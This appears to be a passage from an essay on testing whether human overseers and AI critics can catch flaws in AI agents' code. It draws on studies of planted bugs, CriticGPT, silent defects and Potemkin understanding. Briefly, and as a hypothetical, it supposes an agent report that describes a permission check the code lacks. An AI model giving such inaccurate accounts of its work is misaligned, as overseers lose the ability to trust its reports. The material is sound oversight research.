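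Both sides can be right, because they want the test to measure different things. A college may be glad to admit someone who can reconstruct an essay's theme from ten questions, but that skill is much less useful to an employer who wants to know whether an engineer understands a particular code change. An engineer could infer from the quiz and long experience that both routes in the payroll change check permissions, because such software normally works that way, and could pass without cheating or understanding the change. But the engineer would infer the same thing if the overnight job had no check. Inference from general knowledge is least reliable when the work contains something unusual, which is when the employer most needs an overseer who has read it.

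### Measuring and removing tells

The remedy starts with the no-text baseline:

1. Give the questions and options, without the text, to people who know the field and to AI models from several companies. Reward the people for correct answers, and show each model the options in several different orders.
2. Compare the scores with chance, allowing for any habit of picking one position. Note which questions the guessers answer repeatedly.
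3. Drop those questions, or rewrite them so that the wrong options match the right one in length, detail and subject.
4. Measure again with guessers who took no part in the first round, and report the result beside the ordinary score.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend publishing such baselines, but suspect that researchers omit them because an unflattering result could get a paper rejected from a conference. Companies that sell quizzes have a similar reason to leave them out.

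Rewriting can work well for a single question. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

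Ovcharov found rewriting harder to do automatically. When Sonnet 4.6 saw only the options, replacing the wrong ones with correct answers to similar questions cut its score from 39% to 17%, well below chance. Ovcharov considers the new version just as exploitable, because a guesser could reverse the strategy. Avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the rest would raise the chance of a correct answer to only about 28%. But the new wrong options resembled one another, so a guesser who noticed this could do better by picking the option that differed from the rest.

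Law exams from Swiss universities avoid the problem in another way. Their answer options, such as "i and iii", only refer to numbered statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 scored 23% when it could not see the question. This format would not protect a test for overseers, because an overseer who skipped the text would still see the numbered statements and could judge which of them sounded right.

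### Filtering against one guesser

Ovcharov also tried dropping the questions that a model could guess. He gave Haiku 4.5 each question's options in eight random orders and discarded the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. Random guessing would get five or more right only 2.7% of the time. The filter kept 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20%, slightly below chance. But GPT-5.6 got 51.5% of these questions right from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49%.

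Filtering a test with a guesser that hasn't seen the text removes only the tells that guesser can use. Suppose that, of 100 questions with four options each, 30 have a crude tell, 30 have a subtle one and 40 have none. A weak guesser uses only the crude tells and scores about 48%. A strong guesser uses both kinds and scores 70%. After the test designer drops the 30 questions with crude tells, the weak guesser scores 25%, the same as chance, so the test appears to require the text. But the strong guesser still answers the 30 questions with subtle tells and a quarter of the other 40, for a score of 40 out of 70, or 57%.

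The judges' exam followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 got 79% right on a sample of the discarded questions, which implies a score of about 60% on the whole exam before filtering. The filter therefore removed clues that GPT-5.6 could use, but it lowered that model's score by only about nine percentage points, compared with 18 for Haiku.

Filtering can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word in entailed and neutral sentences. A program can then learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the three relations instead, so that their presence doesn't favour any answer.

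Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive, but did not test how well this works. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a Ukrainian lawyer would notice the same giveaways. If overseers take a quiz unaided, a filter based on the strongest AI models may therefore throw out useful questions that no colleague could have guessed. If they can consult an assistant during the quiz, the designer should include that assistant among the guessers used to filter the questions.

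## Planted bugs as a test of code reviewers and AI critics

An overseer who has to find a planted flaw in the work itself has no answer options to guess from or look up, unlike the participants who faced greCAPTCHA's multiple-choice planted errors. But planted flaws can differ from natural ones in some regular way that gives them away. An overseer who has learned to spot that difference may find most of the planted flaws and few of the natural ones.

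### Error seeding

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM, proposed planting bugs to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. In this method, called error seeding, someone inserts S flaws and gives the program to a reviewer, who finds s of them along with n natural flaws. If planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, the reviewer should find the same share of each, so s/S = n/N, where N is the unknown number of natural flaws. Rearranging gives

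N = nS/s

Suppose a program has 20 natural flaws and someone plants 20 more. A reviewer who finds 40% of each kind finds eight planted flaws and eight natural ones, so the estimated number of natural flaws is 8 × 20/8 = 20, which is correct. Now suppose the planted flaws have telltale signs, so the same reviewer finds 16 of them but still only eight natural ones. The estimate falls to 8 × 20/16 = 10. The employer subtracts the eight natural flaws already found and concludes that two remain, when 12 do. If planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones, the estimate is too high.

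| Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found | Estimated natural total | Seem to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 of 20, because of tells | 8 of 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 of 20, because they are harder | 8 of 20 | 40 | 32 | 12 |

Luck also affects the estimate, even when the assumption holds. A reviewer with a 40% chance of finding each of 20 planted flaws will find between six and ten of them about three quarters of the time. If the reviewer also finds eight natural flaws, the estimate could then range from 16 to 27. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software testing, calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" and advises against putting much confidence in the estimates, but still describes them as better than a guess.

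An employer testing the reviewer rather than the program relies on the same assumption. Suppose passing requires finding at least four of five planted flaws. A reviewer with a 40% chance of finding each one passes about 9% of the time. If tells raise that chance to 80%, the same reviewer passes about 74% of the time without understanding the code any better.

### How planted flaws give themselves away

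Tells can come from the flaw, from the person or program that planted it, or from the way the employer runs the test:

- Size: automatic tools usually plant small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A natural mistake in reasoning can affect dozens of lines.
- Isolation: someone who plants a flaw usually edits code that already works, so the flaw may be the one thing that doesn't fit. When a programmer misunderstands a requirement, the surrounding code often shares the misunderstanding and looks consistent.
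- Location: if the planter always chooses the main function and never a settings file, reviewers learn where to look.
- Style: the planter may name things or lay out code differently from the original programmer. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which tests AI models on security flaws inserted into existing code, warns that models might latch onto sudden changes of style.
- Frequency: a reviewer who knows that every test contains exactly one flaw can keep looking until one turns up, and then stop.
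- Repetition: reviewers who see the same few flaws again remember them, or hear about them from colleagues. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, can likewise come to recognise test items.

In the payroll change, an examiner might plant a flaw by deleting the line that checks permissions in the overnight job. The job's file would still load the permission-checking function without using it, and many code editors highlight unused functions. An engineer could notice the highlight and report the missing check without tracing how a request reaches a payslip. If the coding agent had forgotten about permissions on its own, it probably would not have loaded the function either, so the editor would have nothing to highlight.

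### Planted bugs compared with natural ones

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured how much easier planted bugs can be to catch than natural ones. Twelve AI models reviewed short chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware language, and judged whether each met its specification. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct version, one with a planted bug (a single small change made automatically), and one with a natural bug that an AI model had made when it tried to write the design. The reviewers saw one version at a time. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in nine of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while an AI model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right.

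Both rates are low, but the difference would matter in error seeding. In a program with 100 natural bugs, these reviewers would find about 94 and estimate a total of about 96. That total is nearly right, but they would conclude that fewer than two bugs remain, when between five and six do. The natural bugs all came from one family of AI models and the designs were short, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

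Some artificial bugs look more natural. *SWE-Synth* (2025) describes a method that uses AI to produce bugs for training other AI systems. Eleven people experienced in Python tried to tell these bugs apart from real ones from GitHub. They were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But they saw each bug with its fix and an error log, so they did not have to find it. Bugs that look equally natural to someone who knows where they are can still differ in how hard they are to find.

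### CriticGPT

Overseers can also ask for help from an AI critic, a model that looks for problems in another model's work. Developers have often used planted flaws to train critics as well as to test them. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from the GPT-4 family of models. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
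2. They tried each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
3. They compared several critiques of the altered code, and rated whether each one mentioned the planted bug, invented problems or fussed over trivial ones.
4. The researchers trained a model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

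CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. These reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. When contractors compared critiques of code with inserted bugs, they preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

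This drop doesn't show that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs, because the human critiques of those bugs were probably better. The natural bugs were mistakes by ChatGPT that a person had already noticed, and people found them easier than the inserted ones. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT is more informative. Before the researchers added a final step that searches for longer critiques, this advantage was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

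To look for mistakes that people had missed, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it raised a problem, other contractors read the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who re-rated such answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and its critiques may have persuaded some contractors. But the result suggests that CriticGPT could find natural errors that people had overlooked, even though most of these tasks did not involve code. Critics were less useful on difficult competition problems, where they did not significantly help contractors choose the working program from a pair.

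McAleese and colleagues also checked for tells by training other models to recognise code that someone had tampered with. Small models struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. Like a no-text baseline, this check can expose crude tells, but its results are harder to interpret because a model can also recognise altered code by noticing the bug itself. The small models' poor results are good evidence against the crudest tells, but the larger models' success could reflect either subtler tells or real skill at finding bugs.

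Despite these problems, planted bugs were useful in training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when nobody had specified a bug in advance.

### From synthetic errors to natural ones

More recent experiments show that practice on artificial errors can fail to carry over, even when the errors closely resemble natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small language models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one or more wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then gave each model unfinished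 solutions that ended in an error, and checked whether it recognised the error in its next step. Some of these errors came from the generator used in training. The rest were natural errors by a copy of the model that had trained only on correct solutions. The results included:

| Model and task | Synthetic errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
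| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, where the model still detected most natural errors, the share it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues had designed the synthetic multiplication errors after studying natural ones. When they ran the generator 10,000 times for each natural error in a sample, it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. The models therefore failed on kinds of error that they had probably met in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context, since a model makes them at the points where it is prone to go wrong. The generator put errors at random steps, including many that the model would have found easy, which may have made the errors stand out.

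These models are tiny by current standards, and they were judging errors much like their own, so the figures are weak evidence of how a person would judge an AI system's code. The figures are more useful as a warning about critics built from the same model as the coding agent, which may miss the same errors it does. Choosing synthetic errors more carefully can help. *RXSynth* (2026), which describes a collection of artificial Java bugs, cites earlier work in which training on selected synthetic bugs that resembled real ones worked better than training on a larger unselected set. In another case, training on the whole synthetic set made performance worse.

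### Naming the flaw

Researchers need experts to identify natural errors before they can test critics on them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of long solutions to difficult problems, with expert judgments of what is wrong with them. The subjects are medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Some of the flaws are natural, including all those in the medical collection, which GPT-4 made while answering exam questions. Others are planted, such as those in the science collection, for which GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of 198 to make the errors subtler.

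The medical collection shows why natural errors are hard to use. Clinicians with internet access spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions from their main results because they could not tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong.

In a later version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could recognize a flawed solution and name the same flaw as the experts. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest task used arguments about programs whose conclusions were right but whose reasoning was wrong. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human experts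 did so in 26%. However, the experts' low agreement may mean that some of the arguments had more than one reasonable criticism. An overseer can face the same task, for example if the payroll change is safe only because of a check that the agent never mentions in its report.

Mahmud's chip reviewers also sometimes rejected a faulty design for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy, but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs. GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the bugs, but rejected 59% of the correct designs. If a test contains only flawed work and counts every rejection as a bug found, a reviewer can get full marks by rejecting everything.

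### Silent defects and confident reviewers

People can also actively check an agent's work, miss its flaws, and remain confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, an error the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

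Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also a better indicator than confidence, but mainly when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks.

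Most of the failures happened even though participants had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they saw it without realising what it meant.

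Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task. An employer who planted just one of these defects could therefore pass most of a team or almost none of it, depending on which one they chose.

Participants also became more suspicious during the experiment. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task unexpectedly "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people who expect a trap may check more carefully than they would in ordinary work. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so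 this is weak evidence.

Recchia and colleagues saw a similar change in one of their clinicians. For the last 170 medical questions, they warned the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% correctly. This clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, analysed as a group, showed no significant change. If a test contains many more flaws than ordinary work, some overseers may do better on it than in their jobs.

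### Making planted flaws harder to recognise

An employer could avoid the signs that give away a planted bug by using its own past mistakes. It could ask an engineer to review an old version of the payroll software, with a bug that somebody later fixed. But somebody eventually noticed all these bugs, so they may be easier to find than the ones still in the software. The engineer may also remember the fix, and an AI critic may have seen it in training. The label "buggy" needs checking too. In six of the 120 pairs of chip designs that Mahmud first collected, the supposedly buggy design had no logical error and failed its test only because of the way the simulator worked. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the AI reviewers appeared to miss.

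Writing new flaws for each test keeps reviewers from passing by remembering old ones. But this takes skilled work, and people trying to fool a reviewer can overdo it. CriticGPT's contractors wrote bugs that were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones. A reviewer could miss such bugs and still be good at catching ordinary mistakes. AI systems can write flaws more cheaply, but when Wu and colleagues asked language models for realistic errors, the text often gave the mistake away or the mistake was implausible. The results for *SWE-Synth* suggest that more elaborate methods can do better. Whoever writes the flaws, the employer should plant them in a copy of the code so that nobody releases one by accident.

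Requiring an explanation catches reviewers who reject work for the wrong reason, and including some correct work catches those who reject everything. Neither removes tells, so an engineer who notices the highlighted function in the payroll code can still explain why a missing permission check is dangerous. It is also harder to mark an explanation than to check whether a reviewer found the bug. Mahmud used two AI judges, each of which favoured explanations from its own company's models. A third model had to settle disagreements, and a person had to check the explanations marked as false. On one of Recchia and colleagues' programming tasks, human experts named the same problem as the reference answer only 60% of the time.

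An employer can check for signs that give planted bugs away by mixing planted bugs, past bugs and correct changes in one test. If reviewers find 80% of the planted bugs but only 40% of the past ones, the planted bugs are probably too easy to recognise. A fair comparison takes many reviews, though. If each review took 50 minutes, as it did for McAleese and colleagues' contractors, one engineer would need 25 hours to review ten of each kind. Most employers would have to spread the reviews across a team. The results could then show whether the planted bugs were realistic, but would provide much less information about any one engineer.

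## Restating a conclusion without being able to use it

An employer that can't produce realistic flaws could ask the engineer to explain in their own words why the payroll change is safe. This paraphrase test has no answer options to guess from, and it should catch engineers who never opened the agent's report. But the report already contains the answer, so an engineer can reword it without knowing whether it is true or what follows from it.

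### Remembering the report and picturing the system

The psychologist Walter Kintsch, partly in work with Teun van Dijk, distinguished three things a reader can take from a text. The surface code is the exact wording, which most readers soon forget. The textbase is the set of statements the text makes, however they are worded. The situation model is the reader's mental picture of what the text is about, including the people and objects in it and what happens to them. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) write in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* that the distinction between textbase and situation model has greatly influenced reading research, but that its uses in teaching are less well known.

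The textbase of the payroll report is that both the immediate and the overnight route check permissions first, so only administrators can reach the payslips. An engineer who remembers this much could write, "Whether you want ten payslips or a thousand, the software makes sure you're an administrator before it fetches anything." That sentence shares almost no wording with the report, so it shows that the engineer has remembered more than the surface code, but it doesn't show that the engineer has a situation model.

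An engineer with a situation model pictures a sequence of events. Someone makes a request in the afternoon, the job runs at night, a file sits on a server for some hours, and somebody opens a link in the morning. This engineer can change one event and work out the consequences, such as whether the job checks permissions again if it crashes halfway and restarts. An engineer with only the textbase can't answer that by restating the report, because the report doesn't mention restarts.

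A situation model can also be wrong. If the report describes a permission check that the overnight job doesn't have, an engineer who relies on the report will believe the check exists and may reason flawlessly from that belief. The engineer could also build a situation model without the report, by reading the code and running it. An examiner needs to compare the answers with the software, because comparing them with the report would reward the engineer for repeating its mistakes.

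### Overrating one's own understanding

An engineer who has only the textbase may honestly feel that they understand the change. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied this feeling by asking people about everyday objects such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
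2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, showing how each step led to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and have also found it in experts and children.

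However, if the participants began with a loose idea of what counted as understanding, their ratings could have fallen partly because they adopted a stricter standard, rather than because they discovered a gap in their knowledge.

Whether a code change is safe depends on a mechanism, so overseers may be especially prone to overrate their understanding of why it is safe. Asking them for a causal explanation before they approve the change could send some of them back to the code. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to come up with their own explanations. An engineer who has just read the agent's report can repeat the explanation it gives, and may feel more confident after doing so. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly warns that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as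 such answers become easier to get.

### Patients who repeat back what they heard

Doctors use paraphrase tests, called repeat back or teach-back, with patients who are about to consent to an operation. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* gives a script for gallbladder surgery in which the surgeon asks the patient to state "in your own words" the risks, benefits and alternatives, then clarifies the key points and corrects any mistakes.

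*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) tested repeat back on 575 patients at seven medical centres for American veterans. All the patients went through a computer-based consent process for one of four operations. For a randomly chosen group, the program also prompted the clinician to have the patient repeat back key information before signing, and the clinician could then explain anything the patient had misunderstood. Afterwards, every patient answered 23 to 26 questions about their operation.

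The repeat-back group averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.2% for the other patients. The 3.2-point difference is equivalent to less than one question. It was largest, at 5.7 points, among patients having surgery to clear an artery in the neck. Repeating back added 2.6 minutes to the consent process, and ratings of the quality of decision-making were similar in both groups.

These results show that repeating back taught patients a little. They give weaker support for using repeat back as a test, because patients who had just restated key information, with a clinician there to correct them, still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Some of those questions may have covered things nobody had asked them to repeat. The overall score also doesn't separate patients who could recall a risk from those who could use the information, for instance by recognising a dangerous symptom at home.

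*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a later review, found few surgical trials of the method. It cites a broader review of consent research in which interactive methods, particularly those with teach-back or other feedback, appeared to work best. Only three of that broader review's trials tested teach-back or similar feedback in conversation. All three found better comprehension. This shows that the method helps patients learn, but not that a patient who repeats the information correctly can use it.

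Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, tested recall and use separately, although participants did not have to repeat anything back. They analysed results from 76 patients aged 10 to 18 and 99 caregivers at a Toronto hospital clinic. Participants watched a video or read a form about a registry of children with a type of arthritis, then answered 12 true-or-false questions. They got about 90% of the 11 factual questions right. The remaining question asked whether they were eligible to take part, which required applying the registry's rules to their own case. About 35% answered it correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

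A score that far below chance suggests that many participants made the same mistake. Most of them were not eligible, and they may have assumed that researchers would describe a registry only to people who could join it. Some caregivers may also have been unsure whether "you" meant them or their child. A single question is weak evidence of how well people generally apply what they learn, but a questionnaire with only the factual questions would not have revealed this mistake.

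### Potemkin understanding

Language models can also state an idea correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few good answers are even weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. They argue that short exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake whenever they define or write one, so a single question can expose it.

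Mancoridis and colleagues express this idea mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items such that, for any interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

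A person who answers all the keystone items correctly understands the concept, but this rule covers only the interpretations that people hold. A model can answer them all correctly and still have an interpretation that differs from the correct one, f\*, on other items. This is called Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with no real village behind them. If a model can define a haiku perfectly and still misjudge poems in ways no person would, its definition is much weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student.

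To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, generate examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. After a correct definition, they got the following shares wrong:

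| Task | All seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall classification figure of 0.55, which is twice the models' error rate. They double the error rate on two-option questions so that random guessing scores 1. The models classified roughly 72% of the examples correctly.

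In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. To measure how often models contradicted themselves, the researchers asked each one for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

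In another procedure, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the grades did not match what the researchers expected, and o3-mini did no better than average. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not accept its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also wrongly approve a bad answer. But some mismatches may be slips, since a model can understand what a cousin is and still lose count of the generations in a family tree.

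Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, but they did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Students often learn definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. The researchers recognised this concern and simulated a stricter test that also required correct answers to some classification questions. Models that passed it were only modestly better at answering further questions. However, to count as understanding a concept, a model had to get ten more questions right, which a model that was right 90% of the time would do in only about 35% of cases.

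Some of the grading also relied on personal judgment. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions themselves, and behavioural scientists decided whether Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases. A model could lose marks for disagreeing with an expert on a borderline case. The generation task tests skill as well as understanding, since someone who knows what a sonnet is may still write a bad one. The classification results are more relevant to overseers, who mostly have to recognise whether something is right.

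### Repeats and close variants

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are old by current standards. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family set the same kind of task with different names, wording or picture details. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

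The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also used the six answers to each question to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. By this standard, the five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%.

Much of the drop comes from small chances of error accumulating over many answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real models did better because they often failed the same question repeatedly, so their errors affected fewer families.

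A person with a mistaken idea about a task would probably get several versions of it wrong. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family of four versions, it usually got only one wrong, and failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. This supports Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that models' mistakes lack the regularity that makes short exams work on people. But these 12 models could also answer at least one question in nearly every family, so most of their failures don't seem to come from lacking the concept.

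About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which has little to do with understanding concepts. In about 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. These last errors most resemble those of an overseer who repeats a memorised explanation.

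The scores can't be used to compare models with people on consistency, because Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeats or variants. On single tries, people got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' scores. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, and only question families in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question.

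### Questions that a restatement cannot answer

Mancoridis and colleagues' tasks can be adapted into questions about code, and the altered riddles suggest another form. For the payroll change, an examiner could ask the engineer to:

- Work through a new case: "The overnight job crashes after 300 of 600 payslips and restarts. When does it next check permissions?"
- Classify examples: "Here are four possible edits to the overnight job. Which would let an ordinary employee download a payslip?"
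- Generate an example: "Write an automated test that would fail if someone removed the permission check."
- Correct the explanation: "In this version, the job checks permissions after it builds the file. Which sentences in the report are no longer true?"

An engineer who remembers only the report would have little to help them answer the first three questions. On the last, they might give the usual explanation without noticing what had changed, as the models did with the riddles. All these questions are about the software itself, so an engineer could not answer them just by knowing what the agent would decide, which is what a prediction test measures. The questions also have to be new, because an engineer can memorise these answers too if the agent's report discusses restarts or colleagues pass the questions around.

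Asking several versions of a question makes a lucky pass less likely, but it also fails more people who understand. Suppose engineers who understand the change get each version right 95% of the time, and those who only remember the report get each one right half the time. Assume that their errors are independent. The pass rates would be:

| Rule | Understand (p) | Only remember the report (q) | p/q |
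|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Four versions, all correct | 81% | 6% | 13 |
| Four versions, one error allowed | 99% | 31% | 3.2 |

The strict rule makes a pass much stronger evidence of understanding, but it fails almost one in five engineers who understand the change. Allowing one error passes nearly all of those engineers, but it also passes about five times as many engineers who don't understand the change as the strict rule does. The extra versions may help less than these figures suggest, because a mistaken picture of the system that gives the right answer to one version may give the right answer to all four.

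Questions that require written explanations can also fail engineers who understand the software well but write slowly, are working in a second language, or leave out steps they think are obvious. Participants in the greCAPTCHA experiment complained of losing marks for such omissions in answers about their own research. If 60 of 100 engineers understand a change and a quarter of those 60 explain it badly, a test that depends on good explanations could fail 15 people the employer should trust. A fluent writer who has read only the report may also sound convincing.

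An employer can reduce this problem by letting engineers show what they know without much writing. They could point to the line that checks permissions, choose the dangerous edit from a list, or draw the order of events. But an engineer could guess the edit, or find the line by searching for the word "permission". Writing an automated test is harder to fake, provided the engineer works without an AI assistant. If the test passes on the original code and fails on a copy without the permission check, the engineer has shown how to detect the missing check, however badly they explain it. This requires a working copy of the software, though, and takes much longer than asking for a restatement.

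## Predicting an AI system's decisions by rule of thumb

An employer that wants answers it can mark quickly could show the payroll engineer a proposed change, ask them to predict whether the coding agent would report it as safe, and then run the agent to see whether the prediction was right. This tests knowledge of the agent rather than of the payroll code, but an engineer who can foresee when the agent will be wrong knows which changes to check by hand.

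Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, have long used such prediction tests. They call a system simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. But if the agent calls nearly every change safe, an engineer can score well by always answering "safe".

### New cases and altered cases

Hase and Bansal (2020) use two forms of the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people study some of the system's past decisions and then predict its decision on a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see the system's decision on one case and predict its decision on an altered version of that case. For the payroll software, the employer could show the engineer an unrelated change to the holiday calendar and ask whether the agent would call it safe. Or the employer could ask whether the agent would still approve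 the payslip change if the overnight job checked permissions only after building the file.

An engineer can often predict the agent's verdict on a new change by knowing what kinds of change it tends to approve. To predict how an alteration to a change would affect the verdict, the engineer needs to know which features of that change the verdict depended on. Asking about alterations therefore seems closer to a test of understanding, but the engineer can often answer correctly by repeating the agent's original verdict, because many small alterations make no difference.

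### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose the agent approves 80% of changes. An engineer who always answers "safe" will score 80%, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it looks. The correction compares the engineer's improvement with the most that anyone could have improved on the rule:

share of the gap closed = (overseer's score − rule's score) / (100% − rule's score)

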